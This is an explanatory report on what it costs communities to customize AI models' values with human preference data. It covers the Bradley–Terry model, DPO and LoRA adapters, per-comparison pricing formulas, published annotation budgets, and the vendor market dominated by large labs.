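# Who Can Afford to Customize AI Values: The Economics of Preference Data

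## What does it mean to customize an AI model's values?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, train the strongest models; they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Users ask models factual questions, but they also ask about marriage, grief, politics and how to raise children, where a good answer depends on what the user or the user's community believes is right. Customizing a model's values means changing how it answers questions of this second kind.

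*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses two questions about immigration to distinguish factual questions from questions about values. "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer, while "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgement, and any reply to it takes a stance, even if the stance is neutral. The paper measures a model's value on a topic by asking it many questions of the second kind and averaging how likely its answers are to support, oppose or stay neutral.

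Labs shape these answers partly with preference data, which record which of two or more answers to the same prompt someone judged better. Each judgement is called a comparison, and the person who makes it is an annotator. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that because somebody has to choose the annotators, every model ends up fitted to a particular group. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their 2022 paper on the method that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once. A community outside the chosen group can try to adapt a model to its own values, but it has to pay for the work, with no guarantee that the model's values will change or that anyone will use the result.

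### One prompt, two answers

A lab first trains a model on a vast amount of text, which produces a base model that can continue a passage but is not yet good at answering people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

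The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, and the next is preference training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case example answers for the model to reproduce. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with small models, supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances a model later showed.

Suppose a user writes that their mother died on Sunday and they do not know how to get through the week. The developer has the model write two answers. Both offer condolences, and neither contains a mistake. Answer A also suggests a prayer, says the mother is in God's care, and advises calling a priest or imam. Answer B explains what grief often does to sleep and appetite, and suggests calling a friend or a bereavement counsellor. An annotator reads both and picks one. Most annotators might pick A in a devout community and B in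 a secular one.

Developers ask annotators to choose between two answers because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, people can say which answer is better even when they couldn't write the better one. Some interfaces let annotators record a tie or mark how strongly they prefer one answer; Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie. Most developers then reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference before training, and they usually don't record the reason for it.

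Annotators' choices may not reflect their own views. Labs give them pages of instructions on what counts as a good answer, and Peter and Devlin cite research in which annotators put what they thought the client expected ahead of what they believed themselves. If a church hired its own members as annotators but gave them a lab's standard instructions, it could end up with data that reflects the lab's preferences.

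### Turning choices into scores

Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose 100 annotators from the devout community compare the two answers on grief and 80 pick A. The formula gives 80% when a − b equals the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. For example, if b is 0 and a is 1.39, then exp(b) is 1 and exp(a) is about 4, and 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. Scores of 10 and 11.39 would give the same result, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

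100 annotators from the secular community make the same comparison, and 30 pick A. Their gap is the logarithm of 30/70, or −0.85. A developer who pools the two groups sees 110 votes out of 200 for A, which is 55% and a gap of 0.20. Training on the pool would push the model slightly towards religious consolation, a position that neither community holds, and avoiding this kind of result is most of the case for customization.

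The scores also let a developer rank answers that no one has compared directly. If 70% of the devout annotators prefer B to some third answer C, the score gaps add up (1.39 + 0.85), and the formula predicts that about 90% would prefer A to C. This saves comparisons, but it assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. Lambert notes that real preferences shift with framing and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

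### Two ways to train on comparisons

The older method starts by building a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. They score the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison, then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, to reduce a penalty. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A and both answers score equally, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if A scores 1.39 higher than B and rises to 1.61 if B scores 1.39 higher than A. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

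The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favor answers that score well. The program also subtracts points as the model drifts from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. If training works, a model trained on the devout community's comparisons will also draw on faith when a user writes about a miscarriage or a lost job. It may instead learn another trait the preferred answers shared, such as their length.

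*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model. The method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and scores an answer by how much more probable it is in the model being trained than in the copy. Each comparison adjusts the model directly, widening the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, with a bigger step when the model has the two in the wrong order. The model does not have to write new answers during training. Lambert credits DPO with lowering the barrier to entry, since it needs less computing and is easier to set up, though several studies found that reinforcement learning gets slightly better results. A group with one engineer and a modest budget would probably start with DPO.

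### The routes, from cheapest to dearest

Preference training is only one way to change how a model answers, and most groups would try something cheaper first.

| Route | What changes | Who controls it | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions the model reads; its weights stay as they were | The group writes them, within limits the lab sets | Time to write and test; a little more text to process on every use |
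| Constitution applied when the model answers | The answer, after a check against written principles | The group writes the principles and runs the check; the model's owner controls the rest | Agreeing on the principles; extra computing for every answer |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | The group, if it can download the model; otherwise the lab hosting it | Data, a short training run, someone with the skill to do it, hosting |
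| Full preference training | All the model's weights | Whoever holds the weights | Many comparisons, much larger hardware, a technical team, hosting a whole model |
| Training from scratch | Everything, including language and knowledge | The builder | Text, computing and staff on a very large scale, then preference training on top |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A mosque association could write one saying that users are members of the congregation and that the model should console them from within the faith. The lab decides how far the model complies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the developers who build on its models can override its hard rules, but both can change defaults such as tone, format and even point of view.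 The association's prompt seems permissible under this policy, but OpenAI can revise the policy.

A constitution is a written list of principles. Labs use constitutions during training, where a model judges answers against the list in place of a human annotator. A group can also apply one after training. The model drafts a reply, then the same model or a second one compares the draft with the principles and rewrites whatever fails. This happens with every reply, so the cost grows with use.

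Adapters add trained weights to a model. The usual method comes from *LoRA* (2021), which addressed the expense of keeping a separate full copy of a large model for every purpose. A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then computes with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The group can train B and A on example answers or, with DPO, on comparisons between answers. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines on its own experiments, an adapter matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the added weights can hold. One server can also keep many adapters in memory over a single base model, so a diocese and a humanist society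 could split the hosting bill and still get opposite answers on grief. To own its adapter outright, a group needs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, fine-tune and run.

Full preference training adjusts every weight in the model. It needs far more memory than running the model does, and the group must then host a complete model of its own. Lambert describes large technical teams and heavy spending on data and computing for the leading models. A small group has little reason to train every weight unless it has more data than an adapter can absorb.

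Training from scratch is far more expensive still. Thinking Machines estimated that today's leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. The training produces only a base model, so the builder still has to collect example answers and comparisons to shape its values. Many regional models are not trained from scratch. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) lists Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish models whose developers took an existing global model and trained it further on local text.

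### Values, language, knowledge and tone

Projects that describe themselves as cultural often pay for something other than values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on culture in language models into work on language, cultural knowledge, social norms, and values and preferences. In the grief case, the language question is whether the model can write a decent letter of condolence in Polish, and the knowledge question is whether it can state that Jewish families traditionally sit shiva for seven days. The value question is whether it should offer faith as a comfort to someone who has not mentioned faith.

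Tone is separate from all of these. In an example from Lambert's textbook, a blunt reply and a warm one give nearly the same advice to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the warm one sympathises, then recommends a quick run-through and some rest.

Improving a model's command of a language does not reliably bring its values closer to those of the people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared two families of models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's, with answers from the World Values Survey, an international poll. More capable models matched local opinion better in Portuguese, but there was no consistent pattern in the other languages. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked two American and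 two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. Each pair's answers leaned the same way as surveys of its home country, and switching the prompt between English and Chinese made little difference. The contrast between the pairs is probably overstated, since the comparison kept only statements on which the pairs had disagreed. That choice does not affect the result about prompt language, which is the one that matters to a buyer who hopes to change a model's values through translation.

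Many projects test models' knowledge, perhaps because it is easier to test than their values. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) measured "socio-cultural understanding" partly with 787 questions on subjects such as history, geography and popular culture, and found that homegrown models did not consistently beat foreign ones. Even a perfect score would not show what a model would say to someone who is grieving. Negru and colleagues cite earlier work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models could tell opposing cultural values apart but did not apply them consistently when giving advice, even when told which country the user came from.

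Preference data can blur all of this because a comparison records only which answer the annotator preferred. Lambert describes a reward model as compressing helpfulness, tone, length and the annotator's culture into one number. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular preference datasets and found that the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in wordiness, tone or style and seldom in stance. A group that wants to pay for a change in a model's values needs pairs of answers that are equally fluent, informed and kind, and that differ only on the disputed point.

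Even then, the choice can mislead about an annotator's values. Two annotators may both prefer the secular answer to the grieving user, one because he is an atheist and the other because she is a believer who thinks a machine shouldn't preach, and they would disagree about the next prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore which response they thought was right in a given situation and which values they put first. Answering both questions takes each participant longer than choosing between two responses.

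## What does it cost to collect human preference data?

Preference data are expensive mainly because a person has to read both answers before choosing one. Two short replies may take ten seconds, while two long answers about a medical treatment may take a doctor five minutes. The price of a comparison therefore runs from about ten cents to $20 or more.

### The price of one usable comparison

Five numbers give a reasonable estimate:

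price = (w × t × n ÷ k) × (1 + m)

Here w is the annotator's hourly pay, t is the time in hours that one judgement takes, and n is the number of annotators who judge each pair of answers. k is the share of comparisons that the buyer keeps after checking them, and m is the markup that a vendor, a company that recruits annotators and manages their work, adds to the pay.

Suppose a vendor pays annotators $15 an hour to compare answers to questions about grief. Each comparison takes three minutes, so it costs $0.75 in wages. The buyer discards 20% of the comparisons as careless or unclear, which raises the cost of each usable one to about $0.94. With the vendor's 50% markup, the buyer pays about $1.41. If three annotators judge every pair of answers and the buyer keeps the majority's choice, each pair costs about $4.22.

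Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Price of one usable comparison |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.41 |
| The markup is a third of pay instead of half | $1.25 |
| The buyer discards half the comparisons instead of a fifth | $2.25 |
| A judgement takes five minutes instead of three | $2.34 |
| Three annotators judge each pair | $4.22 |
| Annotators earn $90 an hour | $8.44 |

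Increases in hourly pay, time per judgement and the number of annotators multiply together. An expert who earns $90 an hour and needs five minutes for each judgement costs $14.06 per usable comparison, and having three such experts judge the same comparison costs about $42. The formula leaves out the buyer's spending before the first judgement, such as the cost of writing instructions, which matters a good deal to small projects.

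### Prices that buyers and researchers report

The pay in the example is realistic for general work in English. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models fit particular online communities, paid three annotators about $15 an hour to choose the better of two answers or mark a tie. The annotators did not have to belong to the communities. They were given a written profile of each one and told to set their own views aside. This lets a buyer hire from a larger pool, but the results are outsiders' judgements of what a community would prefer. A group that wants its own members' judgements has far fewer people to choose from.

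*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of reward models built at the company Skywork AI, gives the lowest prices. It estimates that each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 to annotate and took between ten seconds and five minutes. At $15 an hour, ten seconds of work costs about four cents and five minutes costs $1.25, so the price range is believable if most judgements were quick. A new project might not have the same savings. The team reused pairs from public datasets, so they didn't have to write prompts or generate answers. Language models checked many of the factual claims before a person looked at them, and some of the researchers annotated without pay.

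Liu and colleagues prioritized pairs with an objectively better answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide on. By their labels, about three quarters of the pairs were objective and only 6% were highly controversial. Comparisons about grief or immigration come from the part of the pool that Liu and colleagues left until last, so the $0.70 ceiling is probably too low for them.

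To compare human data with AI feedback, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Human or Synthetic?* that commissioning similar human data now would cost $1.30 per sample. They divided an earlier project's spending on crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced. The result is close to the $1.41 in the example, but partly by luck. The $1.30 covers only labor, which accounts for $0.75 in the example. The earlier project, by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, also paid people to hold whole conversations in which they tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, which is a different task from comparing two finished replies. The $1.30 is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

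Pay was much higher for the Community Alignment dataset, which researchers at Meta designed to capture differences in values across five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. The paper gives no price per comparison. If each comparison took three minutes, pay would be $1.40 to $4.50 per comparison, or about $330,000 to $1.05 million for all 233,319, before any fee to the labeling platform. Three minutes may be too short, since annotators chose among four answers instead of two. But each choice ranks one answer above three others, so a developer can turn it into three pairs for training.

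Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the price of human preference data at roughly $5 to $20 per comparison in *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025). The post doesn't break down the price, but the formula gives about the same range under reasonable assumptions. Three ordinary annotators per pair cost a little under $5, and one expert costs about $14. Lambert's figures reflect what AI developers pay for data good enough to improve a strong model, whereas the lower figures come mostly from research teams that managed the annotation themselves.

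Studies that hire crowdworkers directly often report prices of a few cents an item, which can mislead because the price depends on how long each item takes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or $0.083 a comment. Workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it was hostile. Comments in the wider collection had a median length of 14 words, and at the hourly rate of £9 (about $12), the payment covered 11 to 12 seconds per judgement. Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) earned the same hourly rate, but they held conversations with models and gave feedback on the answers, which takes longer. A budget of eight cents an item would therefore be far too low for preference data.

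Hakimi and colleagues also report that the recruitment platform Prolific charged them a markup equal to a third of the workers' earnings. Vendors seldom publish their margins, but Prolific is largely self-service, so 50% seems a fair guess for a vendor that also trains annotators and checks their work.

### Expertise

Professional knowledge has the largest effect on hourly pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the pay that platforms advertise for all kinds of AI training work, including preference comparisons. On December 4, 2026, the platforms' median rates ran from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, from $20 to $141 for law, and from $30 to $110 for software. With the example's discards and markup, a doctor paid $180 an hour who spends five minutes on each judgement would cost about $28 per usable comparison.

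The choice of platform can affect the cost as much as the profession does. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. These are the rates offered to workers, so buyers pay more. The figures do not show whether the higher-paying platforms supply better judgements.

A community that wants a model to reflect its values may not need many professionals, because its ordinary members know best what consoles them. It might still want a priest or a bereavement counselor to judge the hardest cases, and could keep the cost down by sending them only those cases.

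### Disagreement

Annotators often disagree, even about fairly neutral matters. Banerjee and colleagues had two people each compare the same 50 pairs of answers to requests for help and 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80% of the answer pairs and 60% of the summary pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement is harder to reach on questions about values. In the German study, pairs of annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics but only 56–69% of the time on contested ones.

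A buyer can get more reliable labels by hiring more annotators for each pair, but the gain is modest. Suppose most of a congregation prefers answer A, and each annotator independently picks A with probability 0.7. The majority of three then picks A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. The buyer has paid three times as much to raise the chance of recording the congregation's usual preference from 70% to 78%. The same money could have paid for single judgements on three times as many pairs.

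Two projects that labeled other kinds of text dealt with this by saving the extra annotators for the test data. In *QA-Align* (2021), workers matched information across pairs of sentences. One worker labeled each training item for 30 cents, while each test item cost 82 cents because two workers labeled it and a third settled their differences. Hakimi and colleagues bought one label for each of 3,800 training comments and several for each of 1,200 evaluation comments. If a group did the same with 10,000 comparisons and had three people judge only 1,000 of them, it would pay about $17,000 at the example's rates instead of $42,000.

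Majority voting also treats the minority's judgements as mistakes. If a third of the congregation really prefers the secular answer, the vote removes that preference from the data. Zhang and colleagues collected judgements from at least ten people on more than 2,500 prompts so that researchers could study the spread of opinion. Ten judgements cost $14.06 at the example's rates. A community unsure whether its members agree would have to buy some data like this before deciding what to train the model to do.

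### Instructions, pilots and practice

The first version of annotation instructions often fails. Hakimi and colleagues first asked only whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. In a pilot, agreement between annotators was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They split the question in two, and agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. They recruited eight workers and kept six after a qualification test. The $416 includes the test and a later pilot, but not the cost of designing the task.

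Some paid time also goes to practice. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, a study of how people interpret the pronoun "they", Hartmann (2026) gave each participant a 250-word explanation and ten practice items before the 48 items that counted. Four of the 48 doubled as attention checks. About one item in six was practice, even though the task had only three possible labels.

Training annotators adds the most to the cost of each comparison when many people each contribute a little. If training takes 20 minutes at $15 an hour, it costs $5 per person. That adds half a cent per comparison for someone who makes 1,000 comparisons, but 26 cents for someone who makes 19, the median per participant in the PRISM dataset. The median annotator for Community Alignment made 67, so training would add about seven cents to each. A community that wants to hear from as many members as possible will pay more per comparison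 than one that trains a small team.

Each extra question also raises the cost. On the Latent Space podcast episode *RLHF 201*, Lambert said that cost rises roughly in proportion to the minutes a task takes, and that each additional button adds to it. Annotators for Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices in writing. Such explanations help a developer distinguish preferences about values from preferences about tone, but two minutes of typing would raise the example's price from $1.41 to $2.34.

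### Comparisons that teach nothing

Some comparisons are useless even when the annotator did the work properly. Lambert recalled in the Latent Space interview that a team at the AI company Hugging Face had bought preference data under a contract and rushed to complete it. Many of the pairs compared two bad answers, and the team did not know whether it could use them.

For a project about values, the equivalent waste is a pair of answers that take the same position on the disputed point. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to write similar answers to the same prompt, so such pairs are common. If only a quarter of the otherwise usable pairs set a religious answer against a secular one, the price of a comparison that bears on religion rises from $1.41 to $5.63. Checking the answers before paying anyone to judge them is much cheaper. A staff member could read a few hundred pairs in a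 day or two and tell whether they differ on the disputed point.

### Languages with few annotators

Most preference data are in English. Of the 40 million public pairs that Liu and colleagues gathered, more than 95% were in English and about 2.5% in Chinese. The rest were in all other languages, including German, French and Spanish. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that public preference datasets were scarce and multilingual ones even scarcer. Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, but those languages are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, which each have at least tens of millions of speakers.

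None of these projects reports a price for a language with few speakers, and such a language would not necessarily cost more per hour. Pay depends on local wages as well as on how scarce the speakers are. AITraining.jobs attributes part of the gap between the best- and worst-paying platforms to their hiring in different countries. A project that recruits speakers of a minority language where wages are low might pay less than $15 an hour, but one that needs speakers who can also read English instructions, use the software and work to a deadline might pay much more.

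The number of available hours is a firmer limit. With three annotators per pair and the example's other assumptions, 10,000 usable comparisons take 1,875 hours of work. Ten qualified speakers working ten hours a week each would need almost 19 weeks. A shortage of speakers also makes it harder to turn away careless workers. Hakimi and colleagues could reject two of their eight German speakers and carry on, but a project with only three speakers might have to keep them all. Hakimi and colleagues mention the shortage of qualified workers in many languages as one reason to use AI for labeling instead.

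Translating the prompts, the instructions and perhaps the answers also costs money. This cost is much the same whether the project collects 500 comparisons or 50,000, so it adds most to the cost per comparison in small languages, where projects are likely to collect few comparisons.

### Vendor contracts

Developers of general-purpose models usually buy preference data in bulk from vendors. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, delivered in several batches. The buyer throws out much of the first batches, which arrive while it and the vendor are still settling on goals and methods. If the buyer discarded two of six equal batches, each remaining comparison would cost 50% more.

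Lambert gives six weeks as a typical delivery period and treats $500,000 as a smaller contract. At $5 to $20 a comparison, that contract would buy 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons, or roughly 4,000 to 17,000 a week. Liu and colleagues, with fewer than 20 trained annotators, collected 2,000 to 3,000 a week over about nine months. Vendors presumably charge partly for speed, which matters much more to a company racing to release a model than to a religious association or a university.

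The speed can work against a buyer who is new to this. A team has to train on each batch to find out whether the data help, then adjust the instructions for the next one. If its training process isn't ready, annotators spend weeks comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert warns that first-time buyers may see no meaningful improvement in their results. The standard terms can also forbid a buyer to publish what the contract produces, so other groups don't benefit from the expense.

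Even good data lose value as the model improves. Lambert told Latent Space that the first batch may be of little use for training by the time the fifth arrives, because the model no longer writes the kind of answers that the first annotators saw. This mainly affects developers that train a model in repeated rounds, while a group that fine-tunes once on a single batch avoids most of the loss.

### What Llama 2 cost

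The best-known cost estimate for a whole program is for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 after collecting about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta did not say what they cost. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 from Meta*, Lambert first estimated about $20 million, assuming that Meta paid vendors roughly the market rate, and within days cut the figure to more than $8 million. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* explains that the first estimate had mixed up prompts with turns, and that each prompt led to a conversation of about four turns. In the Latent Space interview, Lambert gave $6–8 million as a safe figure and added that Meta might have spent more.

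These numbers are rough. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, which matches neither of the corrected estimates, and *Multilingual Large Language Models* repeats the $8 million figure from Lambert's post. Still, $6–8 million for 1.4 million comparisons is about $4.30 to $5.70 each, close to the example's price with three annotators. That also overlaps the bottom of Lambert's later range of $5 to $20, but this is weaker support than it seems because both estimates rely on his knowledge of the market.

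The comparisons were only part of the expense. In a follow-up post, Lambert estimates that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20–45 million. For Llama 3.1, which Meta released a year later, Interconnects estimates that the stages after the base model alone cost more than $50 million, with a similar amount of preference data but larger models and a team of about 200 people.

Some observers think that human data of all kinds now cost more than computing. A Substack post by ddkang, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compares the estimated 2024 revenue of the main data-labeling companies with the computing cost of training several leading models, and finds the revenue about 3.1 times as large. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because labeling companies sell many things besides preference data and have customers besides the developers of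 those models. Published computing costs also tend to cover only one successful training run, while developers carry out tens or hundreds, as Lambert pointed out in the Latent Space interview.

### From 2,000 comparisons to a million

The table below applies the formula to projects of different sizes. All three prices include the 20% discard rate and the 50% markup. The low price, $1.41, is for one annotator who earns $15 an hour and takes three minutes per pair. The middle price, $4.22, is for three such annotators per pair. The expert price, $14.06, is for one annotator who earns $90 an hour and takes five minutes per pair.

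| Usable comparisons | Low | Middle | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $2,800 | $8,400 | $28,000 |
| 10,000 | $14,000 | $42,000 | $141,000 |
| 100,000 | $141,000 | $422,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1 million | $1.4 million | $4.2 million | $14 million |

A buyer with very simple comparisons could pay less than the figures in the low column. Liu and colleagues use $0.50 a pair in an example budget, and at that rate 10,000 comparisons would cost $5,000. A buyer who needs several experts to judge each pair would pay well above the figures in the last column.

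Almost no one except large companies and governments can afford the bottom row, and the annotators' time is another obstacle. Even at the low price, a million comparisons take 62,500 hours, or about 30 people working full time for a year.

At the other end of the table, preparation can cost more than the judgements. Suppose a staff member paid $50 an hour spends two weeks writing instructions, choosing prompts and running a pilot. That costs $4,000, while 2,000 comparisons at the low price cost $2,800. The preparation adds $2 to each comparison in a project of that size, but only four cents in a project with 100,000. A congregation that used volunteers would save the $2,800, but it would still have to pay for the preparation and ask its members for 125 hours of their time.

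## Why does the market serve large buyers and large groups first?

A few labs provide most of the money in the market for human data, the industry's term for comparisons, example answers and anything else people produce to train or test a model. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals for this work, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other organizations adapt. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

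Mercor's other customers together spent about $55 million. A congregation that ordered 10,000 comparisons at the low price calculated earlier would spend about $14,000, an amount Mercor took in every six minutes.

### The customers of the three best-known vendors

*揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of Mercor, reports that the company pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. A buyer therefore pays $3 for every $2 that contractors receive, a markup of 50%, which matches the guess in the earlier price example. Mercor has told investors it expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay were still its only direct cost, the markup would then be 127%, and the $1.41 comparison in the example would cost $2.13. But Mercor also expects to be selling more tests, simulated workplaces and services to companies by then, so a higher overall margin doesn't necessarily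 mean that comparisons will become more expensive.

Surge AI, a rival, depends on much the same customers. *Surge AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualized revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024 and attributes its growth mainly to about a dozen leading labs. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. The older and better-known Scale AI told Forbes for *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Sacra's is extrapolated from a shorter period and Scale also sells software.

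Scale's recent history shows how much a vendor can depend on a few buyers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. Reuters (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest customer, then planned to leave because they feared exposing their research priorities to Meta. Surge picked up some of the business. Scale has since put more of its investment into helping large companies and governments build their own AI applications. Scale AI (2026) lists BP, Allianz and the government of Qatar as customers, and The Next Web (2026) reports a $500 million contract with the US Department of Defense.

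Mercor is also looking beyond the labs. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that companies can start from a capable open model and train it further with a fraction of the resources that a leading lab needs. This is a sales pitch, but the technical claim is sound and applies to a religious association as much as to a bank. Foody's intended customers are large technology firms, developers of open models and the Fortune 500. The investor forecast that 周 describes is that by 2030, 57% of Mercor's revenue would come from the world's 2,000 largest companies and less than a third from labs. Labs could still be spending far more with Mercor than they do now, because total revenue would be close to $69 billion.

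Buyers are more concentrated than sellers. In AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), a talk on data markets, Sean Cai says each lab uses 20 to 30 vendors because labs doubt any single vendor can grow without losing quality. Cai also says each lab spends $10–15 billion a year on ordinary annotation, which is hard to believe because Mercor, Surge and Scale together took in less than $3 billion in 2025 from all their customers, for all kinds of work.

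### Why vendors prefer large contracts

Lambert says that access to human data depends on relationships. Vendors have a limited supply of good annotators, and they favor customers with big budgets and well-known names. A lab is likely to order again, while a congregation that wants 2,000 comparisons about grief may never do so. The lab's name also probably helps a vendor win other customers and investors.

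The fixed cost of starting a contract strengthens this preference. Suppose a vendor spends $10,000 on each new customer to agree terms, recruit and test annotators, and set up the task, and keeps a third of its revenue after paying the annotators. On a $500,000 contract it keeps about $167,000, and the starting costs take 6% of that. On a $14,000 contract it keeps less than $4,700, so it loses more than $5,000 once the starting costs are included. The vendor breaks even at $30,000, and for smaller contracts it has to charge more per comparison or turn the work down.

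Small buyers can avoid vendors by recruiting annotators through Prolific, but their own staff then have to write the instructions and check the results. They also have few instructions to copy because, according to Lambert, outsiders normally don't see the detailed ones that a lab and its vendor agree on. OpenAI released its full instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert has recovered a copy.

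The data themselves are almost as hard to obtain, because contracts often restrict what a buyer may release. These restrictions can help the vendor sell similar work to other customers and can keep a lab's competitors from training on data it paid for. Very few developers of open models publish their human preference data and how they collected it. Lambert's best examples are the HelpSteer datasets from NVIDIA, which has an unusual reason to help others train models because it sells the chips they use.

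A community that hopes to share its comparisons with similar groups should therefore secure the right to publish them before it signs a contract with a vendor. The vendor might charge little for that right, since it is unlikely to be able to resell data such as one congregation's opinions about grief.

### More demand for experts

Labs also want different work from people now. 周 describes contractors who design whole tasks for a model, with files, a reference answer and a rubric, a list of requirements the answer must meet. For one exercise in finding a software fault, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system records and hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. Mercor advertised $70 to $80 an hour for lawyers who had practiced in China to translate and check legal material. Recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys as much as $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170,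 according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific.

Businesses still pay for ordinary people's opinions. Arena, which grew out of a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, sells these comparisons to businesses. Lambert notes that Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching the service.

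Whether the shift raises prices for a small buyer depends on whose judgements the buyer needs. A patients' group that wants doctors to judge answers about dying now has to bid against labs for the doctors' time. A congregation that wants ordinary members' judgements may find labor cheaper, if labs are buying less of it. The evidence for cheaper labor is thin. 周 relays a Forbes report that Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta on which some contractors earned $21 an hour, then invited them to another at $16. Mercor disputes the reporting and says it had told contractors that the first project was temporary. If pay for general work did fall that far, the price of a three-minute comparison, including the usual discards and markup, would drop from $1.97 to $1.50.

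A small buyer could still find it harder to get a vendor's attention. At a markup of 50%, a vendor earns $7.50 from an hour of work that pays $15, and $85 from an hour of a physicist's time, so it will put its recruiters where the return is higher. A community will therefore probably find cheaper annotators but fewer companies willing to organize them, and its own staff will have to do more of the work.

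Judgements about values are also a poor fit for the kind of data that vendors now sell. In a talk for AI Engineer, Cai predicts that AI will first learn work that someone can check in steps, that has an agreed standard of correctness, and that keeps producing new verified examples. Cai expects programming, which meets all these conditions, to come first and taste to come last. There is no agreed standard for choosing between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user. A community can write a rubric for its own standard, but a vendor can't sell that rubric to a community that disagrees.

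### How many members make adaptation worthwhile

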